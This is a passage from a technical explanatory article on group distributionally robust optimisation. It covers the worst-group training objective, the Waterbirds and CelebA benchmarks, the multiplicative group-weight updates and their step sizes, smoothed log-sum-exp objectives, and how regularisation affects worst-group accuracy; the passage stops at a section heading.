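# Group distributionally robust optimisation: weighting predefined groups of training data by their loss

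## The worst-group objective and the groups it needs

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a machine-learning model to perform acceptably on each of several groups of data that its developers defined beforehand. Ordinary training makes a model good on average, but the model can still perform very poorly on uncommon kinds of example. The people who deploy it often do not know how common those examples will be where they use it.

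Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called its parameters and written θ. For each training example, the loss measures how badly the model's output fits the correct answer. It is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the θ with the smallest average loss over all training examples. Every example counts equally, so a kind of example that makes up one per cent of the data gets one per cent of the weight in the average.

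### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset called Waterbirds that makes the trouble easy to see. They cut birds out of photographs, labelled each one a waterbird (gulls, puffins, mallards and so on) or a landbird, and pasted it onto a new background of either water or forest. In the 4,795 training images they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, gives the counts:

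| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background has a spurious correlation with the label, which means that the two are linked in most of the training data but not in some groups. A model can classify most of these images correctly by using the background and ignoring the bird. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst out of the four, was 60.0%.

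Both figures can hold at once because waterbirds on land count for little in the average. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so a 40% error rate in the group would lower the average by less than half a percentage point. The accuracy measured for this group is more reliable than the 56 training images might suggest, because the designers balanced the backgrounds in the test set, which contains 642 waterbirds on land according to *Out of Spuriousity* (2024).

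Waterbirds is an artificial dataset with flaws. *MaskTune* (2022) reported that it has landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds and background photographs that already had birds in them. But the same worst-group failure also occurs in data that was not constructed to produce it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM model on CelebA to recognise blond hair, and its accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists other shortcuts from the literature, including image textures, rare words in text and clinical heuristics in medical records. Waterbirds remains a standard test, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still uses it, with group DRO as the baseline for methods that have group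 labels.

### Averages and maxima

A group is a subset of the training examples defined by a label known during training. Its prevalence, p_g, is the fraction of the training data in it, and its group loss, L_g, is the model's average loss on its examples. ERM minimises the prevalence-weighted sum of the group losses, Σ p_g L_g.

If three groups have prevalences 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model has losses 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5 on them, its ERM average is 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.41. Its group DRO score is 1.5, the largest of the three losses. A second model with losses 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 has an average of 0.42, so it is slightly worse under ERM, but it is much better under group DRO, with a score of 0.9 against 1.5. The group DRO score does not depend on prevalence, so a group of 56 images matters as much as a group of 3,498.

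Why the maximum, and not some gentler compromise between the groups? The answer comes from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) in general, which is older than machine learning's interest in it. DRO deals with decisions where the probabilities are themselves uncertain. The decision-maker writes down a set of probability distributions that might turn out to be the true one, then picks the decision whose expected loss is smallest under the worst member of the set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They call the set an ambiguity set. In machine learning the usual name is uncertainty set, written 𝒬, and it holds the test distributions against which the model should be robust:

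minimise over θ: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(θ)]

where E_Q is the average under the distribution Q. If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, this is ERM again.

A set that is too large also leads back to ERM. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), Hu, Niu and colleagues examined the common choice of letting 𝒬 contain every reweighting of individual examples within a fixed statistical distance of the training data. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst reweighting moves weight from right answers to wrong ones, and the error rate it can reach depends only on the original error rate. The classifier with the lowest worst-case error is therefore the one with the lowest ordinary error, at least while the worst case stays below 100%. Hu and colleagues proved a similar result for the smoother losses used in training,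 under the stronger assumptions of unlimited data and an unrestricted class of models. They proposed reweighting whole groups instead, so that the weights of all examples in a group rise or fall together.

The usual form of group DRO does this and allows every possible set of group weights. Let P_g be the distribution of examples within group g. The uncertainty set contains every mixture Σ q_g P_g, where the group weights q are non-negative numbers that sum to 1. A model's expected loss under such a mixture is Σ q_g L_g.

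That expression is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Putting all the weight on the group with the largest loss reaches that limit exactly. In the three-group example the training proportions give 0.41 and equal weights give about 0.77, while the weights (0, 0, 1) give 1.5, and no other choice gives more. (If two groups tie for the largest loss, splitting the weight between them does equally well, but never better.) Sagawa and colleagues put the point in the language of linear programming: the maximum of a linear function over the set of possible weights lies at a corner, and each corner is a single group. The search over infinitely many mixtures therefore shrinks to a comparison of a few numbers, and the group DRO objective is

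minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Sagawa and colleagues optimise this objective with an algorithm that keeps a set of group weights q and shifts weight towards the groups with high loss.

### What the maximum guarantees

The same inequality yields the method's guarantee. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, state that for any uncertainty set containing the test distribution, the expected test loss is no larger than the worst-case loss over that set. With groups, this means that a model's loss on any mixture of the groups is at most its largest group loss. In the example, the first model's loss cannot exceed 1.5 and the second's cannot exceed 0.9, whatever the group proportions in the test data.

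This upper bound can be far above the actual loss. If the test data arrive in the training proportions, the second model's loss is 0.42, well below the bound of 0.9, which also covers less favourable proportions. Hu and colleagues considered only group proportions within a chosen distance of the training proportions, and adjusted that distance to trade ordinary accuracy against robustness.

A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers only changes in how common the groups are, and assumes that the data inside each group stay the same. A Waterbirds model with a low loss on all four groups has a guarantee for any mix of forest and water scenes, but not for city streets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) shows how easily the scenery can change with Citybirds, a clone of the dataset that uses urban and rural backgrounds. *Group Distributionally Robust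 Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) loosens the assumption by giving each group its own small uncertainty set, which adds a third layer of optimisation.

The guarantee also concerns a group's true loss, which training can only estimate from the available examples. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) show in *Minimax Group Fairness* that the possible error in this estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples in the group, so most of the uncertainty about the highest group loss comes from the smallest group. In Waterbirds, that group has 56 images. Large neural networks can fit all 56 perfectly and still misclassify new images from the group, and Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO then helps little without strong regularisation (limits on how closely the model fits its training data).

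### Choosing the groups

Developers choose the groups based on which changes they expect, and the method does not test whether those expectations are right. For spurious correlations, they usually define one group for each combination of class and suspect attribute. For example, two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. In MultiNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. The three labels, each with and without such a word, make six groups.

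Crossing bird type with background matters because groups based on background alone can hide a model's reliance on it. Suppose the Waterbirds images were grouped only by background. A model that ignored the bird and predicted landbird on land and waterbird on water would be right on 98.4% of the 3,554 land images and 85.2% of the water images, so its worst-group accuracy would look respectable.

Other applications group data by where it came from. Hu and colleagues suggest using the time and place of collection, because they expect examples gathered in the same situation to become more or less common together. In Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects, the groups are geographic regions. Oren and colleagues group sentences by topic, using a statistical model that finds topics by clustering words that tend to occur together. In work on fairness, the groups are usually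 demographic, such as ethnicity or gender.

Every scheme needs a group label for each training example to compute L_g. The trained model takes only the image or sentence as input, so it can run on data whose group is unknown. Diana and colleagues point out that this matters in credit and insurance, where the law may forbid using a protected attribute as an input. Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires group labels, to sort the test examples into groups.

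### Origins and the link to fairness

Hu and colleagues posted their paper in 2016 and published it in 2018. Their experiments used linear classifiers and groups defined by class label or sub-category. On Adult, a benchmark for predicting income, their method cut the error under the worst allowed shift in class proportions from 30.4% to 19.1%, but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

Several papers took up the idea in 2019. Oren and colleagues applied it to language models. They had found that a model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 32 on such reviews, but 43 when reviews made up only a tenth of the training text and newswire the rest. Their method optimises for the worst-case mixture of topics but caps the weight of each topic. Sagawa and colleagues then applied group DRO to large neural classifiers without the cap.

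Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) arrived at the same objective in *Agnostic Federated Learning* while studying how to train one model on data spread over many phones or other devices. The devices that contribute most data may not resemble those on which people will use the model, so the paper's method trains for any mixture of the sources. The paper also gives a small example in which ERM falls short however much data it has. Two sources of equal size contain the same single input, and the correct answer is always "yes" in the first but "yes" only half the time in the second. ERM learns to predict "yes" with probability 3/4, the pooled frequency, and its loss on the second source is 0.84. Predicting 1/2 reduces the larger of the two sources' losses to 0.69.

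Moving from 3/4 to 1/2 also raises the loss on the first source from 0.29 to 0.69, an increase that the original example leaves out. Loss rises by 0.40 on an easy source and falls by only 0.14 on one that is half noise, which is a poor trade-off unless the second source might make up most of the test data. Much of the later work on group DRO tries to avoid this trade-off for groups that are merely hard.

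Fairness researchers reached the worst-group objective by asking what is owed to the people a model serves badly. Many earlier definitions of group fairness required equal error rates. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) proposed minimising the largest group risk, where risk means expected loss. It also required that no other model do at least as well on every group and better on one, which rules out harming one group without helping another. The group DRO objective lacks this condition, so it gives the same value to a model with group losses of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 as to one with losses of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

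Diana and colleagues call this goal minimax group fairness and argue that it is better than requiring equal error across groups. If a model has the same error on every group, that error is also its largest group error, and the minimax model's largest group error is by definition no higher. Every group therefore does at least as well under the minimax model, and where the two models' group errors differ, the equal-error model makes some group worse off. They also propose a less strict version, in which the developer sets a ceiling on group error and chooses the model with the lowest overall error among those that stay under it.

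These lines of work have since largely merged. In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) treat federated learning, minimax fairness and group DRO as one problem and study how much data it requires. If a learner draws the same number of examples from every group, the total it needs is the number required to learn one group multiplied by the number of groups. If it can choose which group to sample next as it learns, it needs roughly the sum of those two numbers.

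## How the group weights are updated during training

Finding the largest group loss exactly would mean running the model over the whole training set before every parameter update. Training a neural network takes many thousands of small updates, each computed from a handful of examples, so this would require far too much computation. Sagawa and colleagues instead use an online algorithm, which works from a few examples at a time. The group weights q are a running record of which groups have high losses, and each step adjusts them slightly.

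### One step of the algorithm

An ordinary training step computes the gradient of the loss, written ∇ℓ, which is the direction in which a change of parameters raises the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. Group DRO adds the weights to this loop. With m groups, one step runs as follows:

1. Pick one of the m groups at random, each with probability 1/m, and draw an example from it.
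2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on the example and multiply the group's weight: q_g ← q_g × exp(η_q ℓ).
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Change the model, scaling the step by the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

The step sizes η_q and η_θ set how fast the weights and the model change.

Because the loss is never negative, the multiplier in line 2 is never below 1. A group's weight therefore rises whenever the algorithm draws from that group, and falls only when the algorithm draws from another group and line 3 rescales the weights. For the three groups from earlier, with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5, equal starting weights and η_q = 0.5, drawing the hardest group raises its weight from 0.333 to 0.514, while drawing the easiest raises its weight only to 0.356.

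Line 4 is an ordinary training step multiplied by q_g. Since every group is equally likely to be selected, the average step over draws is proportional to Σ q_g ∇L_g, the gradient of the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g. The model's steps therefore lower this weighted loss, while the changes to q raise it.

Line 1 gives every group an equal chance of being drawn. If a program instead drew examples in their training proportions, it would multiply the weights of common groups much more often than those of rare ones, and the logarithm of a group's weight would grow, before rescaling, in proportion to p_g L_g, its prevalence times its loss. With prevalences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5, these products are 0.14, 0.12 and 0.15, so the weight of the group with a loss of 1.5 would grow only slightly faster than that of the group with a loss of 0.2. For the second model in the earlier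 example, with losses of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the products are 0.21, 0.12 and 0.09, and the weight would shift towards the group with the lowest loss. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this frequency bias in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, where they use group weights to train language models on mathematics problems.

### What the step size does

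In practice, each step uses a minibatch, a few dozen examples that the program processes together. If all three groups appear in it, the program can update all three weights at once. With η_q = 0.5, the multipliers are exp(0.1) = 1.105, exp(0.3) = 1.350 and exp(0.75) = 2.117. Multiplying equal starting weights by these and dividing by the sum gives new weights of 0.242, 0.295 and 0.463. If the losses stay the same, a second step gives 0.162, 0.242 and 0.596. The weighted loss rises from 0.77 to 0.92 and then to 1.07, toward its maximum of 1.5.

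| η_q | Weights after 1 step | Weights after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.331, 0.333, 0.336 | 0.315, 0.327, 0.358 |
| 0.5 | 0.242, 0.295, 0.463 | 0.001, 0.011, 0.988 |
| 5 | 0.001, 0.011, 0.988 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 |

While the losses are constant, only the product of η_q and the number of steps matters, so one step at η_q = 5 has the same effect as ten steps at 0.5. At η_q = 0.01, the weights take a hundred steps to change as much as they would in two steps at 0.5, and until then the model trains with nearly equal group weights.

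Real losses change as the model learns. Suppose that after the first step the hardest group's loss drops from 1.5 to 0.5, while the others stay at 0.2 and 0.6. The middle group now has the highest loss, but its weight takes nine more steps to catch up because the weights depend on each group's total loss so far. The formerly hardest group's total is 0.9 higher, and the gap shrinks by 0.1 per step. This delay is the same for every η_q, but a large η_q makes it more harmful. At η_q = 5, most of the weight during those nine steps goes to a group that no longer has the highest loss, whereas at 0.5 the other groups together keep over half of the weight throughout.

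A suitable η_q also depends on the size of the losses. If training brings all three losses down a hundredfold, to 0.002, 0.006 and 0.015, the effect on the update is the same as dividing η_q by a hundred, and the weights almost stop moving. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, avoid this by rescaling the losses at each step, so that the update depends on which groups are harder than the others and not on the overall level. (They also replace the exponential rule with one that can set a weight to exactly zero.)

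### Why not jump to the worst group?

Oren and colleagues had used a more abrupt rule in their work on language models. Their program tracks the average of all losses recorded so far for each topic, ranks the topics by that average, and gives the highest-loss topics as much weight as the per-topic cap allows. Without the cap, the topic with the highest average loss would get all the weight.

A tiny difference in loss can make the weights jump. If two groups have losses of 1.00 and 0.98, their weights become 1 and 0. If the next minibatch reverses the order, the weights become 0 and 1, and the model stops training on the group it was just improving on. These flips can continue, because training on one group alone may raise the loss on the other. Under the multiplicative rule with η_q = 0.5, the same two losses move equal weights only to 0.5025 and 0.4975, and a reversal moves them back. Oren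 and colleagues reduce the problem by ranking groups by their long-run average losses, which change slowly, but Sagawa and colleagues still observed instability with that algorithm in some settings. They regard the gradual update as their key improvement, and it also let them prove convergence for convex losses.

The multiplicative rule is the exact solution of a small optimisation problem. Given the old weights q_old, it picks the new weights q that maximise

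Σ q_g L_g − (1/η_q) Σ q_g log(q_g / q_old,g)

The first sum is larger when groups with high loss have more weight. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new weights are from the old ones and acts as a penalty on large changes. A small difference between group losses therefore changes the weights only slightly. As η_q grows, the penalty shrinks and the update approaches putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss.

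### The smoothed objective

A similar calculation shows what happens when the penalty applies to uneven weights in general. Imagine an adversary who chooses q to make the model's loss as large as possible, and add a reward for spreading the weight out. The usual measure of spread is the entropy H(q) = −Σ q_g log q_g, which is zero when one group has all the weight and reaches its highest value, log m, when the weights are equal. The adversary's problem becomes

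maximise over q: Σ q_g L_g + (1/η) H(q)

To solve it, introduce a multiplier λ for the requirement that the weights sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each q_g to zero:

L_g − (1/η)(log q_g + 1) − λ = 0

This makes log q_g equal to η L_g plus a constant that is the same for every group. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the weights sum to 1, gives

q_g = exp(η L_g) / Σ_h exp(η L_h)

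Putting these weights back into the adversary's problem cancels the separate loss terms and leaves the log-sum-exp of the group losses:

R_η(θ) = (1/η) log Σ_g exp(η L_g)

The sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest term and at most m times that term, so R_η lies between the largest group loss and that loss plus (log m)/η, as Panaganti and colleagues state. In the example with η = 0.5, R_η is 3.04, about double the largest group loss, but up to 2.20 of that can come from the entropy reward. Subtracting the constant (log m)/η does not change which model is best, and it gives a smoothed score between the plain average of the group losses and their maximum. In the example, the average is 0.77, and the smoothed score is 0.84 at η = 0.5, 1.28 at η = 5 and 1.48 at η = 50.

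At η = 0, the average counts every group equally. If the adversary is instead penalised for moving away from the training proportions, the weights become proportional to p_g exp(η L_g), and the objective at η = 0 is the ERM average of 0.41. Applying the same formula to single examples is called tilted empirical risk minimisation. As described in AIhub's *tilted empirical risk minimization* (2021), its parameter can also be negative, which moves the objective from the average towards the smallest loss. The objective is smooth for every finite value of the parameter, whereas a maximum has a kink wherever a different loss becomes the largest.

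Smoothing can soften the trade-off between the easy source and the noisy one in the example of Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, where ERM predicts 3/4 and group DRO predicts 1/2. The smoothed objective with η = 2 is minimised at 2/3. Compared with 3/4, this lowers the loss on the noisy source from 0.84 to 0.75 and raises the loss on the easy one from 0.29 to 0.41. That is about three-fifths of the reduction that group DRO achieves on the noisy source, with less than a third of the increase it causes on the easy one.

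The gradient of R_η is Σ q_g ∇L_g with the weights above, so a program can compute the weights, treat them as fixed numbers and take an ordinary weighted step. Starting from equal weights, the first step is identical to the online algorithm's, but later steps differ because the online algorithm's multiplications accumulate. If the losses in the example stay the same, the online algorithm raises the hardest group's weight from 0.463 to 0.988 in ten steps and on towards 1, while a program that recomputes the weights from scratch keeps it at 0.463.

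Published code does both. The group DRO routine in GOOD, a software library for testing models on changed data, resets the group weights to equal values at every minibatch. Its documentation gives an example setting of η = 0.1, which in the running example would produce weights of 0.315, 0.327 and 0.358 at every step. These weights are close to equal, so the routine would not minimise the largest group loss, as a developer might expect it to.

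### Minibatches and noisy losses

A minibatch may contain no examples from a rare group. Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 for Waterbirds and 32 for MultiNLI. If examples were drawn in the training proportions, a Waterbirds batch would contain 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and about 22% of batches would contain none. The smallest MultiNLI group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so nearly four in five batches would contain none of them. If a program records a loss of zero for an absent group, the group's multiplier stays at 1 while the other groups' weights grow, so the group loses weight because it was absent from the batch.

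Drawing equally from all groups mostly solves this, and the sample commands published with Sagawa and colleagues' code all turn on this balancing. But balancing repeats examples from small groups. In one pass of 4,795 draws through Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land is drawn about 21 times, which makes them easier for the model to memorise. Balancing also works less well with many groups. In an additional CelebA experiment with 64 groups, a balanced batch of 128 would still lack any given group about 13% of the time. GOOD's routine leaves absent groups out of the calculation for that batch.

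Even when a group is present, one or two examples give a poor estimate of its loss. Larger batches help: with a text model, Sagawa and colleagues found that batches of 32 instead of 8 made training less noisy and slightly improved worst-group accuracy. Another remedy is to keep a moving average S_g of each group's loss and update it with the latest batch average ℓ̄_g:

S_g ← (1 − β) S_g + β ℓ̄_g

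Suppose a group with an average loss of 0.6 has one batch with a loss of 4. With β = 0.1, its moving average rises to 0.94, and after twenty more normal batches only about an eighth of that rise remains. In the online algorithm, the same batch permanently adds 3.4 more to the group's total loss than a normal batch would, and the group's weight falls back only as other groups' totals catch up. Fodeh and colleagues also use moving averages, reducing β from 0.3 to 0.03 during training. They call the standard update "stateless", but that description fits GOOD's routine better than the original algorithm, whose weights carry every past loss without discounting it.

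Panaganti and colleagues compute their weights by exponentiating moving averages. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, models trained with their method solved 39.6% of problems in the worst group at the first attempt, compared with 37.7% for a simpler form of group DRO and 33.9% for ordinary training. The simpler form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while theirs spread it across about 24. Their version also corrects for frequency bias, so the moving average may not account for all of the difference.

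A developer can also adjust each group's loss before using it to update the weights. Sagawa and colleagues tried adding C/√n_g, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant, because models generalise less well from small groups. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the group of 3,498 landbirds on land.

### Scaling the loss or resampling the data

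The original algorithm samples groups evenly and scales each model step by the group's weight, q_g. In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) instead sample groups with probabilities q and leave the step unscaled. Both methods move the model in the same direction on average, but they divide the examples differently among the groups. When the weights are 0.001, 0.011 and 0.988, even sampling draws two-thirds of the examples from groups that together carry 1.2% of the weight, while sampling by weight draws almost all of them from the hard group. Soma and colleagues prove a faster convergence rate for sampling by weight.

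With resampling, the program draws low-weight groups less often, so the weight update needs a correction. Soma and colleagues divide the loss by q_g before exponentiating, so that a group drawn half as often counts twice as much per draw. Dividing by a small q_g can make the weight jump sharply. A loss of 0.2 in a group with weight 0.01 enters the formula as 20, and with η_q = 0.5 it would multiply the weight by about 22,000. The method therefore needs a much smaller η_q. Soma and colleagues also report that shrinking the model's step size over time stabilises training and often works better than keeping it constant.

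Panaganti and colleagues chose scaling, which keeps the order of the data and the amount of computation unchanged. They skip the division by the sum and multiply each problem's training signal by exp(η S_g), up to a fixed ceiling. This preserves the ratios between the weights of groups below the ceiling but makes the overall step larger when losses are high.

### A floor on the weights

Multiplicative updates can push a weight so close to zero that the group has no influence for a long time, and if rounding turns the weight into exactly zero, no later multiplication can revive it. With resampling the danger is greater, because the program stops drawing from the group and so cannot notice if its loss rises. The standard protection is to mix in a small share γ of equal weights:

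q_g ← (1 − γ) q_g + γ/m

With γ = 0.1, the weights 0.001, 0.011 and 0.988 become 0.035, 0.043 and 0.922. Panaganti and colleagues define this floor, but they compute the multipliers applied to the model from the weights before mixing, so the floor does not affect them. Their limit on the moving averages has a similar effect to a floor. If every S_g must stay between −C and C, no group's multiplier can fall below exp(−2ηC) times that of another. A cap on any one group's weight, by contrast, changes the objective and leads to conditional value-at-risk.

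### Running time and the published settings

Group DRO adds little computation to training. Ordinary training already computes the loss on each example to get the gradient, so the only extra steps are a multiplication per group and a division. Sagawa and colleagues found that training time differed by less than 5% from ordinary training over the same number of passes through the data.

None of their sample commands sets η_q, so a developer whose losses are on a different scale has to set it explicitly. All of them set the adjustment C to zero. The commands for Waterbirds and CelebA also specify a weak penalty on large parameters and long training, of 300 and 50 passes through the data respectively. These settings match the paper's first experiments, in which group DRO and ERM both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA.

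## When reweighting groups changes the trained model

Group weights affect every step of training, but on CelebA they produced the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training. Whether they change the finished model depends on the shape of the loss and on whether the model can fit all of its training data. These conditions also determine whether the weights need to adapt during training or a developer could choose them once at the start.

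### Fixed weights for convex losses

Upweighting gives each group g a fixed weight w_g before training, usually the inverse of its prevalence, so that every group counts equally in total. Training then minimises Σ w_g L_g, where L_g is the loss on group g, while group DRO minimises the largest L_g.

For convex losses, some choice of fixed weights can do the work of group DRO. A loss is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the losses are continuous and convex, and the allowed parameters and test distributions form convex, closed and bounded sets, then some fixed weighting has the group DRO solution among its minimisers. (The proof finds a saddle point, a pair of model and weights that neither side can improve alone.)

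The weights that reproduce the group DRO solution may be far from equal. In the example of Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, the answer is always "yes" in one source and "yes" half the time in the other. A model trained with fixed weights learns the weighted frequency of "yes", which matches the group DRO solution of 1/2 only if the second source has all the weight. Equal weights give 3/4, the same as ERM.

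Training with the correct group weights may still miss the group DRO solution, because the weighted loss can have other minimisers. Suppose that a single parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, and two groups have losses θ and 1 − θ. The larger loss is smallest at θ = 1/2, which is the group DRO solution. Equal weights make the weighted loss 1/2 for every θ, so training with them could stop at θ = 0, where the second group has a loss of 1. Unequal weights put the only minimum at θ = 0 or θ = 1.

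### A case that no fixed weights solve

Neural networks have non-convex losses, and for these there may be no suitable weights at all. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, z₁ and z₂, and one parameter. The group DRO solution θ* has a worst loss of 0.6. Every fixed weighting instead leads to one of two other parameter values, θ₁ or θ₂, where the worst loss is 1.0. The following losses, simplified for illustration, behave in this way:

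| Parameter | Loss on z₁ | Loss on z₂ | Largest loss | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| θ* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| θ₂ | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The weighted loss at θ* is 0.6 whatever the weights. If z₁ has at least half the weight, θ₁ has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, and if z₂ has at least half, the same is true of θ₂. So for any weights, either θ₁ or θ₂ has a lower weighted loss than θ*. Convex losses rule out this example, because the parameter halfway between θ₁ and θ₂ would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points, which is lower than the loss at θ*.

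Under some regularity conditions, the gradient of a weighted loss is still zero at θ*, which makes θ* a stationary point. But a stationary point need not be a minimum, and training could move away from it. The counterexample does not show that the adaptive algorithm would find θ* either, since the algorithm's convergence proof also assumes convex losses.

Even where good fixed weights exist, a developer does not know them in advance, because they depend on the group DRO solution. Finding them means solving the dual problem, which is to choose the weights that maximise the lowest weighted loss any model can achieve. Testing each set of weights takes a full training run. Weighting groups by inverse prevalence avoids this search, but it reflects only how many examples a group has and not how hard they are.

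*MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) makes this search practical for very flexible models. A loss that is non-convex in a network's parameters can still be convex in its predictions. If the model class can represent any bounded function, some fixed mixture of the groups solves group DRO, and for the usual classification loss, finding that mixture is a convex problem. The method trains one model per group, combines the models' predictions, and adjusts the mixture to maximise the combined model's expected loss. In the two-source example, this correctly puts all the weight on the noisy source.

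When the groups differed moderately in their labels, MixMax improved the accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, by a relative 2.3 to 5.9% over balanced data. These tests used tables of census data and of CelebA's annotations. The theorem assumes that each group's model is the best possible predictor for that group, which is unlikely for a model trained on only 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. When groups contain different kinds of input, MixMax also needs an estimate of how common each input is in each group.

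### Networks that fit every training example

Large networks raise a different problem, even when the weights are well chosen. Suppose a network fits all its training examples so closely that its three group losses are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. Every weighted loss lies between 0.001 and 0.003, so the network is nearly optimal for every weighting, including the ERM average and the group DRO maximum. Many networks fit the training data this well, and the weighted training loss no longer distinguishes between them, although they may differ widely on new images.

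Sagawa and colleagues tested this with two models already trained on other data. They used ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the text model BERT on MultiNLI. They trained each model further with ERM and with group DRO, under standard settings and for long enough to fit the training set. Every model reached at least 99% training accuracy on its worst group. They then repeated the comparison with stronger regularisation, using either a much larger penalty on the squared size of the parameters or early stopping, which ends training before the model fits the whole training set.

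| Worst-group test accuracy, % (ERM / group DRO) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong parameter penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no benefit found |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

In the standard results, the two methods performed similarly on CelebA and MultiNLI, but group DRO was 16.9 percentage points better on Waterbirds, even though both models had 100% training accuracy on every group. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless summarise these results as showing similar performance. The Waterbirds difference is too large to be explained by the size of the test set, since its 642 images of waterbirds on land would give a standard error of only about two points. The difference may have come from the particular training runs. In a later experiment over five data splits, described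 below, ERM and group DRO had almost equal worst-group errors on Waterbirds under a similarly weak penalty.

### What regularisation changes

With a strong penalty, neither method can fit every training example, and they differ in which examples they fit poorly. On Waterbirds, ERM's training accuracy on its worst group fell to 35.7%, while group DRO's stayed at 97.5%. On CelebA, the figures were 40.4% and 93.4%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy in each group, so group DRO's advantage on the training data carried over to new images.

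This took a penalty 10,000 times the usual setting on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. For BERT, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths, and none improved on having no penalty. Early stopping did work for BERT, which they trained for three passes through the data instead of 20. They trained the image networks for a single pass instead of 300 or 50.

The early-stopping row makes group DRO's benefit look larger than it is, because ERM trains poorly in a single pass. ERM's accuracy on waterbirds in the wrong setting is 6.7% after that pass but 60.0% with full training. Compared with the fully trained model, group DRO's gain on Waterbirds is 26 points, not 79. It lowers average accuracy by less. With early stopping, group DRO averaged 93.2%, 91.8% and 81.4% on the three datasets, compared with 97.3%, 94.8% and 82.5% for fully trained ERM.

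Stronger regularisation also helped when Fodeh and colleagues fine-tuned language models to label messages between patients and clinicians. It lowered the validation loss in all nine groups and narrowed the range of group losses from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. They used their own variant of group DRO, so this supports the general point about regularisation more than the original algorithm.

### Adjusting for small groups

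Even with a strong penalty, models generalise worse on small groups than on large ones. In the Waterbirds model, accuracy on the smallest group dropped by 15.4 points between training and test images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Group DRO uses only the training losses, so it treats two groups with equal losses as equally well served.

The C/√n_g adjustment corrects for this by estimating each group's loss on new data, adding more to the losses of smaller groups. The square root comes from generalisation bounds, which usually shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. If training with C = 2 balances the adjusted losses on Waterbirds, the smallest group's training loss ends about 0.23 lower than the largest group's. In ERM, the same terms would only add a constant to the average loss, so the trained model would not change.

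On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps between groups were more even, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The constant C needs tuning. Sagawa and colleagues tried whole numbers from 0 to 5 and found that C = 4 overcorrected on Waterbirds, improving results for small groups but worsening them for large ones.

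### Upweighting as a competitor

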